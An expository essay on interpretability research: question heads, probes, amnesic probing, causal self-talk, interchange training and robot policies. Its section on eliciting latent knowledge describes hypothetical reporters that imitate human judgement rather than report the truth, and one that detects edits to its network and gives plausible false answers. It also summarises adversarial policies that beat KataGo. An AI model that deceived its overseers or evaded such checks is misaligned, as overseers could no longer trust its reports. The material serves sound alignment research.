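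Researchers studied an agent trained on CoinRun by grouping activations that tended to occur together in one of the network's middle layers. They then looked at the screens on which each group was most active and named the groups. Several names were what a player would expect, such as a coin, a buzzsaw or the end of a platform. When the researchers edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on other failures. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised that share to 32.2%, so the network must have had another way to detect them that the search had missed.

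Training on a greater variety of levels made the agent's features much easier to interpret. Two of these researchers judged the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they found 20% of the features interpretable with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess which agent they were rating, but the difference is large. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorise what to do at each point, so it has little need for a general category like "enemy". The levels varied only in how the objects were arranged, and the readable features also represented objects.

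### Why an agent with many goals must have a model

Researchers define "world model" in different ways. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. An internal Othello board can qualify, and a count of spaceships might be part of such a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a model must give the approximate probability that taking a particular action in one state leads to another. This excludes representations of only the current state, such as a count, so the reader who objected to counting is right under this definition.

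Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have a model in the strict sense, even if nobody designed one. Their agent can receive many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. It achieves every goal with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices alone, an algorithm can then estimate P with

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

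Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals, and about 0.05 if it can handle 201. With only two sub-goals the limit is 0.75, which is useless. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the true probability is 0.01, the limit for 51 sub-goals is 0.02, twice the probability.

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals. For example, an agent might have to press one button to bet that at most 30 of its next 100 shots will hit, or another to bet that more than 30 will. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The algorithm repeats the offer with other numbers to find where the choice switches. Dividing that number by 100 gives approximately the chance of a hit.

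The theorem is compatible with the Cartpole example because the Cartpole agent has a single goal, while the theorem requires competence at a wide range of multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about P. The spaceship agent has one goal too, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it. Training it on many goals would be a better way to force it to form a model.

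The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see everything. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

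However, the recovered model is unlikely to be readable. In the test it consisted of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. Six identical ships on a 10 × 10 grid can be arranged in about 1.2 billion ways, and a table of the probabilities of moving between these arrangements has no entry for "enemy". The researchers also choose the states in advance, so the algorithm doesn't discover categories. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

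### Perfect orbits and nonsensical forces

A network that predicts well may not have found the underlying facts that people would use. To test this, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small sample of the gravitational forces acting on the planets. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned this easily, but its force predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In three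 of the five, the force didn't depend on distance at all. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the orbits contained almost no information about that mass, which the force formula requires. The pole's mass posed the same problem. But distance can be calculated directly from the positions, so missing information doesn't explain why the formulas got the distance wrong too.

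Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello. They gave each possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. If the network organises what it learns around the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one with no such training scored 0.708. When they trained a network to output the board, the board it produced was often wrong but had exactly the right set of legal moves.

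Both this result and the high probe accuracy reported by Li and colleagues can be true, although they seem to conflict. A probe that classifies 98.3% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only a third of the time if its errors were independent. The tests also measure different things, since a network can contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues favour the explanation that predicting legal moves requires only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal.

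These results count against the third position more than against the other two. A network trained to predict learns the categories its particular predictions require, and these may fall short of the ones people have. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but only after building his laws of motion into the network's design.

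### Predicting the answers instead of the pixels

Prediction and named features can also be combined by asking questions about the future. KataGo's forecasts of who will own each point of the board already do this, but its questions are fixed. Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, built a system for simulated robot arms that accepts different questions in ordinary English. It receives the current image, a sequence of possible movements and a yes-or-no question such as "Is the red moon touching the blue cube?" It has to answer for the moment after the movements:

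loss = −log p(answer | image, movements, question)

If there are no movements, this is Armstrong's question about the current screen, and the training data included such cases. Berg and colleagues started from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to answer questions about images. They generated new questions and answers automatically from recordings of the simulated arm, using the simulator's data on object positions. The recordings didn't have to show skilled behaviour, and adding clumsy ones made the model's answers more accurate.

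To choose movements, people list some questions for the task, the answers they want and a weight for each. The system then looks for the plan with the highest value:

value of a plan = Σ weight × probability of the desired answer

In the spaceship game, people might ask whether a ship will hit the player (desired answer "no", weight 1) and whether the player will still have the bomb (desired answer "yes", weight 0.2). If moving left gives probabilities of 0.9 and 1 of the desired answers, its value is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Dropping the bomb might give 0.99 and 0, for a value of 0.99, so the agent moves left. A person can read the reason for this choice in the predicted answers.

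Searching through many plans from scratch solved simple tasks almost perfectly, but this was too slow for harder ones. For those, Berg and colleagues used an ordinary policy to suggest a plan and then improved it by following the gradient of its value. In one set of tasks, average success rose from 14.4% to 81.6%, and in another from 45.3% to 76.0%. They also tried a rival system that predicted the future image and then answered the questions from it. On the most demanding tests, the average success rates were:

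| Test | Policy alone | Predicting the image | Predicting the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pushes in sequence | 4% | 4% | 56% |
| New combinations of colour and shape | 54% | 61% | 82% |
| New background colour | 56% | 39% | 71% |

Predicting pixels came second here, though it had produced the most readable memory in the experiment by Das and colleagues. Das and colleagues measured what a decoder could read, while Berg and colleagues measured how well a plan worked. An image predictor also has to get the whole scene right, and a small error where the gripper meets a block can ruin a plan. PaliGemma's earlier training probably also explains part of the advantage.

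This design addresses the objection that counting isn't modelling, but people again had to choose the questions and weights for each task. The training answers also depended on knowing the true position of every object. In a preliminary test, general-purpose vision-language models answered correctly from images alone 87% to 92% of the time, which may be accurate enough to replace the simulator as the source of these answers. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, raises a doubt about tasks that need fine spatial detail, because a description in words may omit what the robot needs.

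*Grounded World Model* (2026) avoids a fixed list of questions in another way. Its network learns, without language labels, to predict future video in the internal representation of a model that already relates video to text. A fixed readout can then measure how closely a predicted future matches any description a person writes. People don't have to choose the features beforehand, but they have to trust how the older model relates words to video.

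### The cost of naming categories later

Leaving out the list mostly postpones the work of choosing categories. Ye and colleagues needed between 300 and 5,000 labelled screens to train their bottleneck agents. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 labelled episodes of Sokoban, and the labels were easy to get only because a program could generate them. Someone looking for categories afterwards also has to either guess what to look for or sort through groups of activations by hand.

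A failed search is also hard to interpret. If a probe can't find a count of ships, the network may have no such category, or it may store the count in a form the probe can't read. In Othello, anyone who stopped after the linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the network had no usable representation of the board. When a question head can't count ships, people know that training has failed and can continue it.

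In return, people may find categories they would not have listed, and labels can't have distorted the ones they find. Armstrong seems not to have noticed how well this suits his original purpose. He rejected agents with a built-in model because finding it would take no skill, but a feature that training has tied to a question head is almost as easy to find. Human brains have no question heads, so looking for categories that formed without labels is closer to the task he wanted to practise.

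Named features would still be useful for checking the results of that exercise. One group of researchers could train several agents, some with question heads and some only to predict, then remove the question heads. A second group, without knowing which agents had answered questions, would search all of them for the categories. The first group could then count the trained categories that the search missed.

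## Whether a correct answer shows that the agent uses the category

An agent that counts ships correctly must have information about their number in its activations, but this information may not affect its moves. Only the first of the three positions predicts that training on questions will make the agent use it. The third relies on probes, but probes, like question heads, can read a feature without showing what else in the network depends on it.

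### Readable facts that a task can't use

Two studies of language networks from 2020 established the point. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help those networks choose an answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

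The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did about equally well on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which the tense varied. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been learned from other text. When these representations started at random values instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%. This was still above chance, and again accuracy hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

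In an artificial version, the network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half the strings had a "c" inserted at a random place. The "c" was unrelated to the correct answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Training puts no particular pressure on a network to discard irrelevant information, since keeping it in the activations need not raise the loss.

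However, when Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the network's representation from 10 to 600 units, the small ones did the task just as well but contained less information about a property the task didn't require. This suggests that a simplicity penalty would remove some unused information, so finding a count of ships in a small, heavily penalised agent would be better evidence that the agent uses it than finding one in a large agent. This holds only for agents trained on play alone, because training a question head to answer correctly keeps the count in the network whether or not the policy needs it.

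In a more recent example, Jiang and colleagues tested robots whose policies mostly reached for the wrong object, even though probes identified the requested one almost perfectly.

### Removing a feature

If an agent uses a feature, removing it should make the agent worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for some property, such as a word's part of speech. If h is the list of activations and w the probe's list of weights, the edit is

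new h = h − (w · h / |w|²) × w

The probe's score on the new activations, w · new h, is always zero. Another probe may find the same property in a different direction, so they repeated the step until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then had to predict words from what was left. Any such edit can do damage, so for comparison they also removed equally many random directions:

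| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted, no removal | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes identified where phrases began and ended with accuracy far above the 59% achieved by always guessing the same answer, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

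In the table's experiments, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points. Both drops were somewhat larger than those from removing random directions. So the same network can use a feature a little in one setting and not at all in another. Elazar and colleagues also note that they edited only the last layer, and earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

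Removal is harder to interpret when two features are correlated. In the version of the spaceship game with a bomb, a crowded screen is usually a bright one. Erasing the count could also erase much of the brightness, and the agent would then waste bombs even if its policy had used only brightness. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by supplying the true value of the property as a new input, retraining the layers after the edit and seeing whether performance recovered, which it did for part of speech. This check could mislead in the game, because a policy that had relied on brightness might learn to use the true count instead.

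Removing the feature, even cleanly, shows only that it matters in some way. To find out whether the agent's play changes with the number of ships, researchers have to change that number.

### Ducks, tags and a memory reset

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) at DeepMind trained agents whose behaviour would follow their answers, and defined two standards for judging this. Correlational faithfulness is the extent to which an agent's behaviour is consistent with what its question head reports. Causal faithfulness is the extent to which the agent's behaviour changes to match when someone changes the report. An agent with two separate memories of the same fact, one for answering and one for acting, could meet the first standard perfectly and fail the second.

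Their task, DaxDucks, takes place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Each outer room contains an identical-looking duck. The ducks have the tags "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" and "plork", and the agent can read a tag only by entering the room and looking at the duck. Each trial starts in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." Touching any duck ends the trial, and touching the right one earns a reward. Before the next trial, there is a 10% chance that the tags are shuffled; otherwise they stay where they are. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so an agent that remembers the tags can go straight to the right room most of the time.

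The agent was model-free, with a recurrent memory. Its question head, which Roy and colleagues call a decoder, reported which room each tag was in, and it learned from the true locations. They compared three ways of connecting it:

ordinary: next memory = f(next observation, memory)

fed back: next memory = f(next observation, answer, memory)

memory reset: next memory = f(next observation, answer, earlier memory)

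In the ordinary design, the agent doesn't receive the answer as an input, so changing the answer can't affect the agent. In the second design, the agent does receive it, but computed it from memory it still has. The answer therefore contains nothing new about the ducks, and because it is a random draw from the head's probabilities, it can be less accurate than the memory. Training is unlikely to make f depend on it. Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent likewise performed no better with predicted features as an extra input.

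The third design, causal self-talk, gives the agent a reason to use its answer by taking away its memory. The agent computes the answer from its current memory, and the training procedure then replaces that memory with one from earlier in the episode. In these experiments, the replacement is always the blank memory from the start of the episode, so the answer is the only source of information about where the tags are.

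Roy and colleagues tried three objectives for what the agent should achieve after a reset:

- **Reward.** The resets happen during play, with a probability of 3% at each step, or about 150 times in an episode. The agent has to carry on from the blank memory and the answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for finding the right ducks.
- **Memory reconstruction.** The resets are simulated on recorded episodes. With m for the memory that the agent really had at the next step and m′ for its memory after a reset, the extra loss is |m′ − m|².
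- **Policy distillation.** The resets are again simulated, but the agent has to reproduce its own choices instead of its memory. The extra loss is Σ γ × D(π ‖ π′), where π gives the probabilities of the agent's moves with its memory intact, π′ gives them after a reset, and the sum runs over the following steps. The factor γ can reduce the weight of later steps, but here it was 1 throughout.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. For example, if the only choices are left and right, and the intact agent goes left with probability 0.9 and the reset agent with probability 0.5, then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

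### What changing the answer did

To measure correlational faithfulness, Roy and colleagues took moments when the agent was in the central room and recorded the probability that the head gave to the instructed tag being in the room the agent visited next. To measure causal faithfulness, they started each trial by inserting a false answer that placed the instructed tag in a random room, then recorded how often the agent went to that room next. An agent that ignored the answer would pick that room about a quarter of the time.

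All the designs had similar correlational faithfulness, meaning that the agents' reports fitted their behaviour about equally well, and all the agents earned similarly high rewards. Feeding the answer back raised causal faithfulness barely above chance, while all three kinds of training with resets raised it substantially. Roy and colleagues plot these results, from up to ten training runs per method, but do not state percentages in the text. The difference in causal faithfulness, despite similar correlational faithfulness, is still strong evidence against judging agents by their answers.

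They then replaced the four reported locations with one sentence about the instructed tag, such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." Causal faithfulness was weaker overall. Training on reward worked best and policy distillation worked moderately well, but memory reconstruction either disrupted play or had no effect on faithfulness. Roy and colleagues suggest that faithfulness may have been weaker because the four-part answer covers every tag and the single sentence covers only one. Four tags can be placed in four rooms in 24 ways, and a sentence about one tag leaves six. A reset therefore erases most of what the agent knew about later trials. That explains a loss of reward better than a loss of faithfulness, because the sentence still names the tag being tested.

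Another test used true answers instead of false ones. The tags changed places before every trial, so the agent could not rely on memory and would normally have to search. When the researchers inserted the correct locations at the start of each trial, agents trained with resets used them to collect more reward. So people could steer the agent through its question head, and this worked best with the version trained on reward.

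The experiment doesn't show that the ordinary agent had separate categories for answering and acting, which limits what the results imply for Armstrong's proposal. The agent was bound to fail on causal faithfulness, because the researchers changed the answer and not the memory behind it. The agent must also have used some record of where the tags were to earn its high reward, and the head may have read the same record.

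The success of the reset agents is also limited. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they had to reset the memory whenever they changed the answer. An agent trained this way can act on its answer when it has nothing else to use, but it may still act on its memory when the memory is intact. They also note that the answer must contain everything relevant to behaviour, which is unrealistic outside a simple task. Resetting to a more recent memory could avoid both problems, but they did not test this. They caution that the reward-trained version may have done so well because accurate answers and high rewards go together in DaxDucks, which needn't be true elsewhere. Policy distillation depends less on this, since it trains the agent to do what it would have done anyway.

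Resets would achieve little in the current spaceship game, because the next frame shows all the ships again. The designers would have to show the ships briefly and then hide them, so that the agent had to remember how many there were when deciding about the bomb.

### Swapping a two for a five

Interchange intervention training changes the internal value directly and needs no memory. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a short program that describes how a decision should depend on some intermediate variable. They choose a group of units in the network to play the part of that variable. Training then takes two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the chosen units' activations from the source run into the base run. The network should now give the output that the program gives when its variable undergoes the same swap:

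swap loss = Σ loss(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

The sum runs over pairs of inputs. If it reaches zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching changes to the two have matching effects.

For the spaceship agent, the program might be "count the ships, and drop the bomb if there are at least four". Suppose the base screen has two ships and the source screen has five. The procedure runs the network on the five-ship screen, copies the activations of the units chosen to hold the count, and puts them into the run on the two-ship screen. With a count of five, the program drops the bomb. If the network's policy depends on brightness, it still responds to the dim two-ship screen, so its probability of dropping the bomb might be 0.02. The loss is then −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss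 is about 0.1.

Unlike the gradient of the answering loss, this gradient reaches the policy head's weights. It increases the weight on the count and reduces the weight on brightness, because after the swap the two disagree and only the count predicts the right move. On ordinary screens they nearly always agree, so ordinary training does little to favor one over the other. The two-circuit agent has a low playing loss and a low answering loss, but not a low swap loss.

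Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network why correct behaviour isn't enough. The network has to output "true" only if its inputs x and y are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two units:

first unit = 0.45x + 0.05y

second unit = 0.05x + 0.5y

The network outputs "true" if its units add up to more than 1. When both inputs are true, the total is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, and for every other input it is at most 0.55, so the network is always correct. The first unit is supposed to stand for x and the second for y. Now suppose that both inputs are true, but the first unit's value is replaced with the one it has when x is true and y is false. That value is 0.45, so the total is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, and the network no longer outputs "true". The program still would, since the swap only replaced one true value with another.

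The network had relied on a small contribution from the wrong input in each unit. Its ordinary accuracy was 100%, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong output, so its interchange accuracy was 81.25%. One training step on a swap raised the interchange accuracy to 100%.

The method requires more from people than Armstrong's proposal does. They have to specify both which feature they want and how it should affect play, and for a complicated game nobody may know how it should. Policy distillation in DaxDucks avoids this problem by using the agent's own behaviour as the target. People also have to decide which units should hold the variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that different choices can give different results.

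A swap loss of zero also doesn't guarantee that the units contain a count. The bomb program treats four, five and six ships alike, so units that only encode whether there are at least four ships would pass every swap. Keeping the question head would help if it reads the same units, because it needs the exact number. Even then, if all the ships are the same size, the units could measure lit area instead, and copying the area from a five-ship screen would have the same effect as copying a count of five.

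Geiger and colleagues compared their method, interchange training, with multi-task training, in which the network also learns to report the program's intermediate values. They describe multi-task training as probing in which the probe's errors can change the network, so it closely resembles a question head. Their three tasks included using the top-left digit in a square of four handwritten digits to choose one of the other three, and turning a written command into a sequence of actions in a grid world. On all three, interchange training gave the best results on unfamiliar combinations and produced networks that followed the program more closely under swaps. All three tasks were supervised, so the networks didn't have to discover good moves from a reward. Still, the advantage of interchange training suggests that learning to report the variables wasn't enough to make networks use them as the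 program did.

### Whether better answers make better robots

Robotics offers a more practical test, because many companies and laboratories build robot policies from models that can already answer questions about images. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether teaching such a model more about physical scenes improves its control of a robot arm. They turned each model into a policy by adding less than 1% more parameters, so that the results would depend mainly on the original model.

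Before the robot training, the researchers gave versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, extra training, each on one of seven sets of tasks. These included pointing to locations, estimating distances, and answering 667,000 questions about recorded robot movements. The models got better at answering. The one trained on robot movements improved by 60% on test questions about those movements, and the one trained on pointing improved by about 20% on pointing questions.

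Every policy built from a model with extra question training did worse at controlling the robot than the policies built from the original models, though in most cases only slightly. The test was Calvin, a simulator in which the robot receives five instructions in a row. The original policies completed an average of 3.86 instructions with 3 billion parameters and 4.06 with 7 billion. The best policy with extra question training came from a model trained on both robot questions and general ones, and it nearly matched the original.

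General skill at answering questions did not reliably predict control either. Across nine models, it correlated with control on Calvin but not in the two other simulators. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on a set of tasks called SimplerEnv.

Zhang and colleagues also report a result that points the other way. They cut recorded movements of a real robot into discrete codes and trained a model to produce the codes as answers to questions. Then they trained it as a policy and tested it on SimplerEnv:

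| Training on movement questions | Success, vision layers fixed in robot training | Success, vision layers trainable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Vision layers fixed | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Vision layers trainable | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Training on the questions helped a lot when it could change the vision layers and the later robot training could not. When both could change them, the gain was 3.1 points, which is three more successes in 96 trials and could easily be chance. The answers here were the robot's own movements, so the questions amounted to extra practice at control. The experiment is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that describing a scene and acting in it require different visual features.

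These studies don't refute Armstrong's proposal. The question training came before the robot training, so nothing required the model to keep its answers accurate while it learned to act, and no simplicity penalty rewarded sharing between the two tasks. An and colleagues trained both at once and did get better control, but only when they blocked the answer gradients. The robot results show that answers can improve without actions improving, and vice versa, so neither improvement is a good measure of whether the actions depend on the answers.

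### Four agents and a changed count

A direct test of the proposal would train four agents on the version of the spaceship game with a bomb. One would have only a question head, one only a simplicity penalty, one both, and one neither. The ships should vary in size, so that brightness is an easy but imperfect cue. After training, the researchers would use the same kind of probe to find the count in each agent's trunk, since two of the agents have no question head to read it from.

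They would then swap counts between screens, as in interchange training but without updating any weights, and measure how far play moves towards what the new count calls for:

use score = (drop rate after swap − drop rate on base screen) / (drop rate on source screen − drop rate on base screen)

Suppose an agent drops the bomb on 5% of two-ship screens and 95% of five-ship screens. If putting the five-ship count into two-ship screens raises the rate to 50%, the score is (50 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the count accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means it has no effect.

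The possible explanations predict different patterns:

| Agent | Questions are enough | Questions need the penalty | Policy keeps a cheaper cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | low | low | low |
| Question head only | high | low | low |
| Penalty only | low | low | low |
| Both | high | high | low |

Armstrong's argument corresponds to the middle column. The quantity to estimate is how much more the penalty helps when there is a question head:

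(both − question head only) − (penalty only − neither)

If the four scores were 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, this would be 0.4. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several penalty strengths, because a penalty above the sharing-cost threshold could make the policy go back to using brightness. They would also need several training runs per agent, and should compare agents of similar skill, since a more skilled agent may use the count more for reasons unrelated to the questions.

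A high score could be misleading if the probe's direction also contains brightness. Swapping between two screens with the same number of ships but different brightness would reveal this, because the swap should not change play. A low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may ignore the number of ships or may play using a second count that the probe missed. Removing every linear trace of the count, as Elazar and colleagues did with parts of speech, would help distinguish these cases. If the agent then plays much worse while the swap has no effect, a second count becomes more likely. Training a fifth agent with the swap loss would also help check the test, which would be at fault if even that agent had a low score.

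Published work covers parts of this design. Geiger and colleagues came closest, because they applied the same swaps to networks that had learned to report a variable and to networks trained to use it, but they studied training objectives rather than simplicity. Roy and colleagues used reinforcement learning and a question head, but changed the answer instead of the trunk. Bush and colleagues changed the trunk of a Sokoban agent and redirected its play, but that agent had never answered a question.

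## Whether the answers stay true in unfamiliar situations

In the four-agent experiment, the researchers can count the ships on every screen. A question head would be more useful on screens that people can't check, but they can't label those for training either. On those screens, it answers by whatever rule it learned from the labelled ones, and several rules may fit the labels equally well.

### Four ships or three

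Suppose some enemies in the spaceship game can cloak themselves. A person can't see a cloaked ship, but it slightly distorts the stars behind it, and a network trained to predict future frames learns to use the distortion to predict that a ship is about to appear. People label the screens with cloaking switched off, so every label is correct. These labels fit both a question head that reports the ships that are there and one that reports the ships a person would count. Given a screen with three visible ships and one cloaked ship, the first would answer "four" and the second would answer "three".

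Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), two months after Armstrong's post. In their main example, a network predicts what a security camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A plan that hides a theft from the camera can look as good as one that prevents the theft, even though the network may have to represent the theft to predict the video. So they add a question head, which they call a reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers.

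This head might not answer harder questions truthfully, although they find it plausible at first sight that it would, since the network has already worked out what is happening. They describe two heads with the same training loss. The direct translator converts the network's own description of the situation into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If people missed one ship on one training screen in every 100, the human simulator's average squared error would still be zero, while the direct translator's would be 0.01.

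### When a simplicity penalty favours the wrong rule

If both heads fit the labels perfectly, even a weak simplicity penalty can decide between them. In the spaceship game, the outcome may depend on how the trunk happens to store the ships. Suppose that the trunk is fixed, the head's answer is a weighted sum of two units and the penalty is weight decay:

| What the two units store | Weights for reporting all ships | Penalty | Weights for reporting visible ships | Penalty |
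|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible ships, cloaked ships | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| All ships, cloaked ships | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 |

The unit for cloaked ships is zero on every labelled screen, so its weight doesn't affect the answering loss, and the penalty shrinks that weight to zero. As a result, the head ignores cloaked ships with the trunk in the first row but includes them with the trunk in the second row. Training on prediction could produce either trunk. Correct labels for screens with cloaked ships would favour the truthful rule, but people can't provide those labels.

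Christiano and colleagues make a more general argument about complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the network. A direct translator only has to define each human concept in the network's terms, which may be much simpler. But these definitions get longer as the network's description of the world moves further from the human one. If a network describes a room as atoms, counting the people in it takes a complicated function. As an invented example, if the human model has a complexity of 100 units and each extra level of description adds 20 units to the translator's complexity, the penalty favours the human simulator from the sixth level on.

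This problem can arise even in a small game agent, as the cloaking example shows. A count of ships is easy to define from their positions, but imitating people can be simple too. If people just count the ships they see and the network already stores which ships are visible, the head can imitate them without an elaborate model of human reasoning.

### Other penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties on other properties of the head, and for each they describe a case in which it fails:

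| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Computation time | It can look up what the network has already worked out | The training questions may require little human reasoning, while looking things up in a huge network takes long |
| Use of activations computed late | The network may represent the theft before it finishes the video | The network may establish that people will be fooled before it establishes whether the theft happens |
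| Working with many different networks | A translator depends on the details of one network | A simulator can check for that network and give nonsensical answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers in different situations | A simulator treats each situation separately | It can learn to pass the checks that people are able to make |

They thought penalising computation time was more promising than penalising complexity, because hard enough training questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

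Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives counterexamples to all the main families. One family resembles Armstrong's question-answering route, in which the head trains alongside the network from the beginning. While the network is simple, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer, and the head would then need only small changes to stay truthful as the network improves. But the network might develop a completely different way of predicting alongside the old one. The head would then need a second translation, and it might be simpler to imitate people wherever the new method applies.

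Another proposal resembles the swap tests for causal faithfulness. Researchers would edit the network's state until the head gave a different answer to one question, then check whether its other answers changed sensibly. In the counterexample, the head monitors a few activations for signs of editing. When it detects an edit, it responds as if to a hypothetical question and gives answers a person would find reasonable.

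Several people suggested training the head in simulations, where a program can supply the right answers. This is a good solution for a game, because labels taken from the game's memory would include the cloaked ships. But the Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone could build enough realistic simulations of the real world, and a head that translates directly in a simulation might not do so outside it.

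Christiano and colleagues deliberately ignore how likely the possible networks in these counterexamples are. They want a method that works in the worst case, so one coherent failure is enough to reject a proposal. High accuracy on checked cases therefore can't rule out that a question head will imitate people, though the argument doesn't show that any particular question head will.

### A group that KataGo thought was safe

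KataGo's ownership labels come from finished boards, so training on them doesn't teach it to imitate human mistakes. Its ownership predictions can still be wrong in positions unlike those it trained on.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Their best opponent won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be stronger than any human, yet a novice could beat that opponent. KataGo lost these games because it failed to protect a large group of stones that looped back on itself. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

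Its score forecasts could be just as wrong. Wang and colleagues measured this for a different weakness, in which KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and let the game end. This weakness could be exploited because the rules for computer Go count stranded stones that human players would normally remove. Across 250 such games, KataGo's forecast after its last move was a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86.3. The opponent's network predicted the scores almost exactly, which shows that networks of this kind can make accurate forecasts in these games.

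The evidence about KataGo's ownership forecasts is indirect. The score is essentially the difference between the numbers of points the two players own, so giving one point to the wrong player changes it by two. To agree with a score forecast 221 points too high, an ownership map would have to be wrong on at least 110 of the board's 361 points. But KataGo produces the map and the score as separate outputs, which don't have to agree. Running the public version of KataGo on the published games and comparing its maps with the final boards could show whether the maps were wrong too. Since the ownership forecast plays no part in choosing moves, even a correct map might not have saved the group.

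### Counting the same liberties twice

A liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Wu, who created KataGo and posts as lightvector, suggested in *Ars Technica article about go* that the network counts liberties by following a group's stones in every direction until it reaches the ends. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he explained that each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points. Each stone could add its own liberties to the total from the previous stone and pass on the result. This works for a line of stones or a group with branches. But a large ring has no end, so a ring with three liberties might seem to have six after two trips around it and nine after three.

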